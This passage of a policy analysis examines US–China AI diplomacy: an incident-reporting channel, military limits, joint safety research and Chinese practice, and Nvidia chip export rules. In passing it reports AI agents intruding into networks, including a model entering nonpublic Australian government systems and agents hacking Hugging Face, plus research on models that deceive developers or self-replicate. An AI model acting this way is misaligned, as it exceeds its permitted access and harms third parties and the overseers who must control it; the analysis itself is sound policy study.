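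This is a reasonable case for talking to gather intelligence, and the talks could succeed by Chu's standard even if China changed nothing. But it makes exchanging safety information harder, because a Chinese official who reads that remark has good reason to say as little as possible about what has gone wrong in Chinese laboratories.

### Preventing misread incidents

Suppose a Chinese company's AI agents break into an American power company's network without being told to. Washington might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese government and retaliate. The incident channel is meant to prevent that. American agents could cause the same misunderstanding in China, since the agents that hacked Hugging Face were American.

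For the channel to work, the developer must notice the incident and tell its own government. That government must decide the incident is serious enough to report, and someone with authority must send the warning quickly. The other government must then receive the warning, believe it and hold back.

#### Which incidents count

The governments have not published a common definition of a reportable incident. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Bessent's proposal defined incidents by their consequences, covering those that could threaten national security, while Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to China's state broadcaster, writes mainly about models that go out of control or escape, which defines incidents by what the model did. A model that escaped its test environment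 and harmed nobody would clearly fit Yuyuan Tantian's definition but might not fit Bessent's.

OpenAI has disclosed a case that shows the difficulty. During an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered nonpublic parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individuals. It is hard to say whether Washington should have told Beijing about a minor intrusion in a third country, but a model that can do this in Australia can probably do it in China.

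Nuclear safety offers a precedent. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention that requires countries to report accidents that could spread harmful radiation to other countries. China and the United States later joined it. In 1990 experts added a seven-level scale of severity. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?") proposes a similar system for AI, starting with a joint classification of risks. It also calls for deadlines and for consequences if a government fails to report, which goes further than anything Bessent has proposed. The proposal is not an official negotiating position, but it suggests that some people in Beijing want more than a telephone line.

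#### Whether anyone answers

In 1999 American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, although the two presidents had had a direct line since 1998. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. A likely reason is that Chinese officials cannot safely say anything until the leadership has decided on its position.

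An AI incident channel would therefore need staff who are allowed to share basic facts before their leaders have decided on a political response. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, told Lim and Kok that the channel doesn't require strategic trust because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. He thinks designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, agrees that the channel would be easy to set up but doubts that the two governments will use it effectively. Lim and Kok also point out that the proposal leaves out private companies, which will usually be the first to know when something goes wrong.

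#### Whether the warning is believable

A government that had ordered a cyberattack could also use the channel to call it an accident. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. Suppose that a government discovers an intrusion and thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it was an accident. The other side would send an explanation in 80 percent of accidents, but it would also send a false one after 60 percent of deliberate attacks. Once a message arrives, the chance that the incident was an accident is:

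(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57

The message has barely helped. Now suppose a warning has to come with technical logs that are hard to fake, or arrive before the victim has noticed anything. An attacker would seldom do either, so the 60 percent might fall to 10 percent, which would raise the result to 0.89. These numbers are hypothetical, but they suggest that the channel should reward speed and evidence. Both have drawbacks, since logs may reveal how a company's model works.

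A believable channel also makes silence more suspicious. With the first set of numbers, hearing nothing lowers the estimated chance that an incident was an accident from 0.5 to 0.33, and with the second, to 0.18. If a Chinese company hid an accident from Beijing, Washington would hear nothing and be more inclined to suspect an attack than if the channel had never existed. The channel therefore can't work well unless each government has good rules for its own developers.

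Public signs that the channel was working might include named offices, regular test messages and, eventually, a warning that one side had sent and the other had answered. If the channel were never used, it would be hard to tell whether there had been no serious incidents or neither side had reported them.

### Agreeing on limits

Another aim of the talks is to rule out some uses of AI. The two leaders would have to agree on a limit, order their armed forces or developers to follow it, and make sure they obey. Each side would also need either a way to check the other's compliance or its own reason to keep the limit.

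The Lima statement has completed the first step. Outsiders can't tell whether it changed anything in the later steps, because both countries' nuclear command systems are closely guarded secrets. Both governments may well be complying, but they might have done so without the statement, since each has a strong interest in keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement may be most useful to officials on both sides as something to cite against a future proposal to automate more of the process.

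The Shenzhen understanding would cover much more, but its scope is uncertain. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. A commander who launches a swarm of drones and lets them choose their own targets would satisfy the second version and arguably violate the first. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so American forces could probably follow the second, looser version without changing anything. The governments would need to publish a common text and then reflect it in their doctrine, procurement rules or exercises for the understanding to affect conduct.

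Neither government has accepted limits on developing AI itself. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In his Caixin essay, Gilad Abiri suggests that the talks should next address what developers must do before releasing a system. Compliance would be easier to observe than with a military rule, since outsiders can see whether a company published a safety evaluation and when it released the model. They would still learn nothing about models the company keeps for its own use.

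### Building expert networks

The slowest way the talks might succeed is through repeated meetings that create a group of specialists in both countries who know each other and share a vocabulary. These specialists would then have to gain influence at home and use it. Something like this happened in arms control. According to Medeiros, contact with Americans helped build the community of Chinese specialists that later made China better at carrying out its nonproliferation pledges.

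That took about two decades of fairly continuous contact, and the AI talks have had little continuity. More than two years passed between official dialogues, and different parts of both governments then took charge, so the officials who had begun to learn the subject in Geneva were not leading the talks in New York. Rubio's mention of technical-level conversations is mildly encouraging, but he didn't say who had taken part or how often they had met. Signs of progress would include the same technical staff returning to successive meetings, with the agencies that supervise AI developers also taking part. Later, official texts might include language that specialists had worked out together. Unofficial dialogues have maintained some of these contacts, but Lee's finding that China's safety specialists have much less authority than its security and industrial ministries applies to those dialogues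 too.

Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, sees the September agreements as an attempt to make stability less dependent on two leaders. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), he points to their emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management. There is some reason to doubt that this will work, because Beijing has cut off such contact before. It cut several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and it suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

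The AI talks have survived two smaller quarrels, though a dispute over Taiwan would be a harder test. On September 8 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, which is known as distillation. China called the accusation groundless, but its negotiators still came to New York twelve days later. On November 16 the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, and Xi still met Trump three days later.

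### Is China talking because the United States is ahead?

Stanciuc reports that after the New York meeting, Bessent called for greater openness between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". In November, Bessent added that the American laboratories' lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. These remarks suggest that China is willing to talk because the United States is ahead, though he did not say so outright in either. If that is true, Washington should protect its lead partly to keep China in the talks.

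The timing gives some support to the idea that an American lead makes China willing to talk. The agreement to resume talks came a month after the release of Mythos, when China had just seen what a leading American model could do. But the United States was also ahead during the two years without talks, so a lead is not enough. Other changes in 2026 could explain China's willingness equally well. The two governments were repairing their trade relationship, and AI agents had begun to cause serious incidents that neither side could ignore. China has also promoted its own proposals for governing AI at the United Nations and elsewhere, which suggests that it wants a say in the rules whether or not it is behind.

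Being behind could also make China want to talk for reasons that don't help the United States. The weaker side usually learns more from exchanging technical information, and it gains more from any limit that slows the leader. China would therefore behave much the same way whether Bessent's theory is right or, as critics suspect, it wants to use the talks to catch up.

The claim would be weakened if Chinese models caught up with American ones and Beijing kept talking on the same terms, or if the American lead grew and Beijing lost interest. A fair test would require deciding in advance how to measure the gap, because otherwise almost any level of Chinese interest could be made to fit the claim afterward. Lim and Kok say China's models are now only slightly behind, so the first situation may arise fairly soon.

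### Delay, concessions and the reasons to talk anyway

Critics fear that Beijing will use the talks to buy time or extract concessions. In 2024 de la Bruyère and Picarsic predicted that it would offer cooperation in exchange for advanced American technology. The public record does not yet show such a bargain. Greer kept export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment out of the New York talks, although Stanciuc notes that Beijing has wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than anything else. Washington does license some chip sales to China, but it decided to do so before the talks began, and in November it added restrictions.

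Because trade negotiators now handle AI, either side could offer a tariff cut in exchange for cooperation on AI without acknowledging the connection. In September the leaders extended their trade truce by two months and endorsed plans to reduce tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each country. The published terms don't link these steps to AI, but when one negotiation covers both subjects, it is hard to tell what each concession was for.

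The evidence of delay is stronger. A person involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian that there had been very little time in September and that the governments would take up the specifics in November. By the end of November, neither government had publicly announced a threshold, a staff or a list of contacts. Stalling by Beijing, a president who dislikes guardrails, or two bureaucracies with much else to negotiate would explain this equally well. We cannot tell from the public record which side was slower.

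Delay would do serious damage if the United States were holding back its own precautions while it waited, but so far it does not seem to be doing so. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks one meeting could not be expected to produce more than a commitment to keep talking, and that substance will follow once there is trust. That is plausible for a first meeting, but without a deadline the same argument could excuse any number of later meetings that achieve nothing. A stronger argument for the talks is that they take little effort and a misread incident could be catastrophic, so they are worth holding even if their chance of success is small. They would be harder to justify if officials started postponing sanctions, security rules or warnings to companies for fear of upsetting Beijing.

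## Does joint safety research make a rival's AI safer?

Supporters of joint safety research hope to make Chinese AI safer without asking Beijing for a concession. A runaway model can do the same damage whichever country built it, so the United States gains if Chinese developers get better at preventing accidents. Under their plan, researchers from both countries share safety methods, Chinese laboratories adopt them, and their models become safer as a result, with little dangerous capability leaking in the process.

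| Step | Signs that it holds | Signs that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers share methods | Joint papers, code and tests keep appearing | Contact produces only statements, or travel and security rules prevent it |
| Laboratories adopt them | Developers use the methods before release and publish the results | Companies sign pledges but publish no tests |
| Models become safer | Outside testers find fewer dangerous failures | Companies test more, but failure rates stay the same |
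| Little capability leaks | The shared work is of little use for building stronger models or weapons | A partner gains an ability it could not have learned from published research |

Every step needs a comparison with what would have happened anyway. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has a 60 percent chance of adopting a test that its own researchers helped design, and a 50 percent chance of adopting it after only reading about it. The joint project then raises the chance of adoption by only 10 percentage points. The harm needs the same comparison, because cooperation does not leak a method that anyone can already download.

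### How much joint research is there?

The most detailed study of how rivals could cooperate on AI safety is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025). They distinguish collaboration, working jointly on a goal, from coordination, declaring a common aim and pursuing it separately. They report that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' largest foreign partner and has stayed ahead since. But Americans write a large majority of their safety papers without a foreign co-author, so Chinese researchers may still have worked on only a small share of them.

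Other counts are less encouraging. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on bias in AI, found 13 joint papers by American and Chinese authors, against 29 by American and British ones. The 13 made up about 3 percent of the 389 papers with American authors. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford figures showing that joint US–China publications on AI roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021. It also links a falling share of international papers in machine learning from 2020 to 2024 to less collaboration between the two countries.

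Accounts of the trend since then seem to conflict. The China Focus essay on the collapse of official cooperation argues that research cooperation on AI governance has intensified. Its main example is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which has met twelve times since 2019 and published a glossary of AI terms with parallel American and Chinese definitions. Writing from the Tsinghua side of that dialogue, Xiao (2026) reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly. Both accounts may be right, because dialogues and statements have multiplied while it has probably become harder for American and Chinese engineers to build things together.

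### Which research is safest to share?

Bucknall and colleagues worry that a joint project could advance AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They rated four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
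|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standards and protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues based these ratings on judgment rather than measurement, and they did not try to rank the benefits. Two of them work for the Safe AI Forum, which organizes dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists, so they have some stake in finding cooperation feasible, though their reasons are easy to check.

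Verification is well suited to joint research because it tests a developer's claims, such as which data it used to train a model. Neither side has to learn how to build a better model. The main dangers are that an inspector counting the chips in a data center could also see its security systems, and that a partner who helps write a verification tool could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

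The paper rates standards even more favorably because they mostly record what both sides already know. For instance, the two sides can agree on a definition of an AI incident without revealing any incidents. Governments sometimes use standards bodies to favor their own industries, and the paper gives a Chinese example from telecommunications, but it considers such misuse the exception.

Evaluations are riskier because testers have to draw out a model's full ability to find the worst it can do, and the techniques for doing that can also make the model more useful. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems. Testing whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons also requires specialist knowledge that governments guard. And a developer can use a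 reliable score for a dangerous ability to measure its progress toward that ability.

Work on making models behave well can have the same problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models both safer and more capable. By contrast, a standard can require a laboratory to test for deception but doesn't provide a way to prevent it. Countries that cooperate only in the areas least likely to leak therefore give up some of the direct safety benefit.

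Sharing safety technology with a rival has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Few methods for controlling advanced AI are likely to be this easy to share without revealing sensitive details of the AI system.

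### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known meetings of Western and Chinese AI scientists are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China convened the first near Oxford in October 2023. Four more have followed, and the statements they issue have become more specific.

In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Other red lines concern seeking power, deceiving developers, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and carrying out cyberattacks. In Venice that September, the scientists asked developers of advanced systems to submit a "safety case", a documented argument that a system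 is unlikely to cause harm. They also called for early-warning thresholds and for independent funds for safety and verification research. These funds should eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with models that deceive their developers. The latest meeting, in London in April 2026, turned to the use of AI by criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing large-scale harm to society") reproduces the London statement. The statement predicts that groups with minimal resources will gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. It calls on governments to require testing before release and to delay wider access to dangerous models where the tests justify it. For models whose weights anyone can download, it recommends removing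 the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, since nobody can recall such a model after publication.

Misuse by criminals is probably the easiest subject for the two governments to work on together, because neither wants outsiders to have these abilities. But their common interest is limited. Werbach (2025) points out in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the same uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws, have military and intelligence value, and that neither country is likely to give them up.

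### Did the dialogues change Chinese practice?

The organizers said that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines, but officials can easily do that at a meeting. Better evidence would be a change that a Chinese company or agency made after contact, that organizations without such contact did not make, and that China had no strong domestic reason to make.

The timing fits best for Zhipu, a developer now called Z.ai. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement in March 2024. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu agreed to a set of international safety commitments, the only Chinese company to do so there, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But ByteDance's head of research had also signed the Beijing statement, and ByteDance did not join the Seoul commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the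 Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, organized a domestic version of the Seoul text, which 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. It closely resembles the original, so foreign practice evidently influenced it. The IDAIS dialogues are a less likely source, because no CAICT official signed an IDAIS statement until July 2025. DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed the pledge that year.

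The influence is easier to trace in research. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reported tests of leading models for risks that included deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons. The state-backed laboratory sorted the results by "red lines", which no model may cross, and "yellow lines", which give early warning. Two of its researchers had signed the Venice statement, which used both ideas. American developers' safety policies contained similar thresholds by then, so the laboratory could have learned of them from those policies instead. But a government worried only about censorship would have had little reason to test whether models copy themselves, which suggests that foreign research affected what Chinese scientists chose to study.

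Two participants in the Shanghai dialogue now help write AI safety standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs a working group on the standards that first met in March 2026, and that CAICT's Wei Kai is a vice-chair. Zhou told the group to anticipate frontier risks and to explore ways for countries to recognize each other's test results. The Venice statement had similarly asked states to recognize each other's safety frameworks. But the group's other vice-chairs come from cybersecurity bodies and a police research institute, and they have different priorities.

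#### Domestic reasons

Those priorities explain much of what China has done. In early 2026 many Chinese users installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a person's computer. According to Concordia AI, the cybersecurity emergency center and the Ministry of State Security warned of its dangers, and the main standards body then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing it safely. Foreign scientists didn't have to persuade them. Some of China's other AI rules do nothing to stop a model from escaping control. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that China increasingly writes political requirements into its technical standards for generative AI.

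Domestic rules can still produce practices that foreigners would want. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that binding requirements to label content and report incidents gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some measures. Overall, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba received grades in the D range, as did Meta and xAI. Z.ai's leaders had taken part in the dialogues, but nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba appears among the signatories of the first four. Three companies are too few for a real test, but their similar grades don't suggest that attending made a large difference.

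#### Learning without meeting

Chinese researchers also learn from American work by reading it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that Chinese output on AI safety rose from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. Speakers at an event in China said American and British safety groups had inspired them. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) finds that, in science generally, Chinese researchers cite American work far more than Americans cite theirs. If publication spreads most safety methods, joint research adds less and leaks less than its supporters and critics expect.

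Chinese companies do seem to have changed their practices in 2026. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mention a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for hacking. A few months earlier, the London statement had called for delayed releases and access controls. But Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model that same April, and several serious incidents followed, so Chinese companies had other reasons to be careful.

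It is less clear that models have become safer. In May, Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia AI's earlier *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, although it had been a central subject of the dialogues for years.

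### Pugwash and the Soviet Union

Supporters of scientific contact often cite the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists from East and West to discuss the danger of nuclear war, and the first conference met two years later in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits the conferences with influencing several treaties, including the partial ban on nuclear tests, the limits on missile defense and the ban on biological weapons. Historians disagree about how much influence the conferences really had.

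The test ban shows why. Washington wanted inspectors on Soviet territory to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but Moscow regarded inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes". That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three of them, along with two or three inspections a year. Kennedy wanted more inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The scientists' idea had reached both leaders, but the treaty the two countries signed in 1963 avoided the problem of verifying a ban on underground tests by leaving them legal.

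Contact between scientists may have changed Soviet minds about missile defense. From 1964, Americans at Pugwash argued that missile defenses would only make the other side build more missiles. Their Soviet colleagues were skeptical at first, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the same argument when American leaders made it to him. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defenses. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits contact between scientists with part of this change. But by then the United States had begun to build its own missile defense system, which gave Moscow a reason to want limits regardless of that contact.

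Evangelista also argues that the structure of the Soviet state mattered. Outsiders had few ways to reach its decision makers, but a leader they convinced could change policy quickly. China's system is similarly centralized. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, where companies and universities understand frontier AI best but governments hold the power. Chinese institutes have closer ties to the state than American ones do, which may help them bridge that gap but makes it harder for Americans to know whether a Chinese colleague is speaking freely.

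Biological weapons are the worst precedent. Pugwash scientists worked on the subject for years before governments agreed to a ban in 1972. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

Scientists had a clearer effect when they worked on ways to check compliance with arms agreements. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed seismic stations near the main Soviet test site. Two years later the American and Soviet governments measured each other's nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues cite as a model for AI. A 1974 treaty between the two countries limiting the size of underground tests finally came into force in 1990. The scientists' work mattered largely because it was ready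 when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an agreement. Dong, like Wagman, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that AI agreements need not wait for trust.

### The science agreement of 2024

The United States and China have a general agreement on scientific cooperation, but it does little to support AI safety research. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in 1979, and later governments usually renewed it every five years. It lapsed in August 2024, and that December the two governments extended it for five years in a narrower form. According to the State Department, it now covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. The revised text also adds provisions on researchers' safety, data access and dispute settlement.

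Universities and companies can still work with Chinese partners because the agreement never directly governed them, but they have to do so without official backing. The two governments would probably need a separate agreement for any joint work on verification.

### Does cooperation give away technology?

Critics of joint research can point to Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft set up in Beijing in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Bucknall and colleagues write that foreign ventures like it gave China's technology industry a significant boost. In *CCP on the Quad* (2024), a committee of the House of Representatives identified almost 9,000 papers that had both Chinese co-authors and American defense or intelligence funding. More than 2,000 of them had authors from China's defense research and industrial base.

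Statistical evidence supports the critics too. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that made American scientists warier of Chinese partners. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023) compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans. The quality of the first group's publications fell after the campaign began, which suggests that American partners had been improving Chinese science.

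The United States also benefited. Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) found that after the National Institutes of Health began investigating undisclosed foreign ties, American life scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive than those with partners elsewhere. In 2015, a team at Microsoft Research Asia published deep residual networks, a design that let engineers train much deeper neural networks, and AI developers everywhere adopted it. Xiao reports that an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face.

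None of this evidence concerns safety research alone, and it does not show which country gains more. The objection is strongest against joint laboratories and shared computing, where a partner gains skills and equipment it can use for any purpose. The Westinghouse thefts are a warning about such projects. The objection is much weaker against an open-source tool that checks how much computing power a developer has used, because China could download the tool even if its engineers had not helped write it. Their help would still be useful, because Beijing is more likely to accept an inspection tool that its own experts have taken apart and tested.

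## Did selling AI chips to China produce the dependence it was meant to?

A government can stop chips at the border, so they are easier to restrict than published safety tools, which anyone can download. Advanced AI chips do the calculations needed to train a model and to run it for users (inference). Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that developers want most, so Washington has a large say in how much computing power Chinese companies can buy. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration let Nvidia sell Chinese companies chips that were somewhat behind its best, partly to keep them dependent on American technology.

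### The case for selling

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the plan in a television interview in July 2025. He said that China was "more than capable of building their own" chips, and that the United States should sell it enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack", according to Quartz. The dependence would be largely on software, because developers program Nvidia's chips with the company's own tools and would have to rewrite and retest a great deal of code to switch to another maker's chips. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

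Supporters also expected Chinese sales to help pay for American research. Huang estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion, as Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval* reports.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wanted to take market share from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips (Lowe 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). The reasoning, according to the Rhodium Group, a research firm, is that if Washington bans every chip above a fixed level of performance, Huawei gets the whole Chinese market as soon as it can make a chip at that level. A "sliding scale" would let Nvidia sell better chips as Huawei improved, so that Huawei never had the market to itself.

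The last argument is about leverage. If Chinese AI ran on American chips, Beijing would have something to lose in a confrontation with Washington.

Each claim implies a prediction.

| Claim | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers stay on American technology | They buy American chips in large numbers when Washington allows it | Sales stay small after Washington allows them |
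| Sales pay for American research | Nvidia spends noticeably less on research without Chinese revenue | Its spending grows anyway |
| Sales slow Chinese chipmakers | Huawei and others sell fewer chips than they would have | They sell all they can make |
| Sales preserve leverage | China gives something up to keep the supply | China limits the supply itself |

The chip sales were meant to make China dependent, not to liberalize it, so its failure to become freer is no evidence against them. But they have the same weakness as the earlier trade policy, because Beijing can take the chips now and prevent the dependence from developing later. American officials also said publicly what they hoped the sales would do to China, as their predecessors had done with trade.

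Opponents thought the immediate benefit to China was too large. Senator Elissa Slotkin wrote to Lutnick that every chip sent to China narrows the gap between the American and Chinese militaries (Slotkin (2025)). She compared the sales to President Truman giving the Soviet Union nuclear material. The comparison is strained, because most buyers want AI chips for ordinary commercial work. But a commercial data center can also do military work, and the United States cannot take chips back once they are delivered.

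### The H20 reversals

The United States first restricted AI chip sales to China in October 2022, with a fixed performance limit. A fixed limit gets stricter with time, since American buyers move on to faster chips and Chinese buyers cannot. Nvidia designed slower versions of its chips for China, and when Washington tightened the rules a year later, it designed another, the H20. By the measure the export rules use, the H20 has about 15 percent of the processing power of the H200, a chip Nvidia sold elsewhere, but its fast memory makes it good at inference.

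In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales by requiring a license for them. Nvidia had sold about $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended that month. The administration reversed itself in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue.

By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. At the end of July Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to ask whether the H20 contained hidden ways to track it or shut it down, which the company denied. TechRadar cites reports that Lutnick's remark about addiction had also insulted Chinese officials. Beijing already worried about relying on American chips, and the insult may have mattered less than hearing a member of Trump's cabinet confirm that this reliance was the goal of selling them.

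Chinese companies bought very few of Nvidia's H20 chips after Washington reopened the market. On Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), executives reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October 2025, about 1 percent of H20 sales in the quarter when the ban began. They said the large orders they had hoped for never came.

### Licenses from Washington, limits from Beijing

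On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds (Covington, 2026). In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now judge each license application on its merits instead of presuming they should refuse it.

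The rule covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000. That figure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do in a second by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H200 scores 15,832 and the H20 scores 2,368. Applicants also have to meet several conditions:

- exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to American customers for use in the United States
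- the exports may not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need
- an independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment
- the buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users in China and several other countries

All of these protect American supply or control who uses the chips. None requires Chinese developers to test their models for dangerous abilities or to report accidents. Officials spoke of keeping leverage over Chinese AI, but they did not use any of it in the rule to make Chinese AI safer.

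The more lenient review applied only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips had to enter the United States before they could go to China, and the US government collected its 25 percent as an import tariff.

Four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks doubted that the plan would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said in an interview reproduced by Advisor Perspectives (2025), and he thought this was because China wanted semiconductor independence. At the time, China was considering up to $70 billion in incentives for its own chip industry.

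He was largely right about the next eight months. Washington had approved about ten buyers by May 2026, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but every purchase also needed approval from China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. In July, Li (2026) still described deliveries as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first meaningful deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. American licenses reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000. Beijing wanted most of those chips kept off the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run that many.

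About 600,000 Nvidia chips had piled up in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report from early November. It also cites a July report that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and that officials wanted companies to use them for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference. If all ten buyers had US licenses for the reported maximum, Washington had approved up to a million chips, and Beijing might admit less than a fifth of them.

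Nvidia's own figures also show modest sales to China. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation there, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. That revenue was only about half of what it had earned from the weaker H20 in early 2025.

### Nvidia's halt and the November rules

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors the company was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of this generation to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

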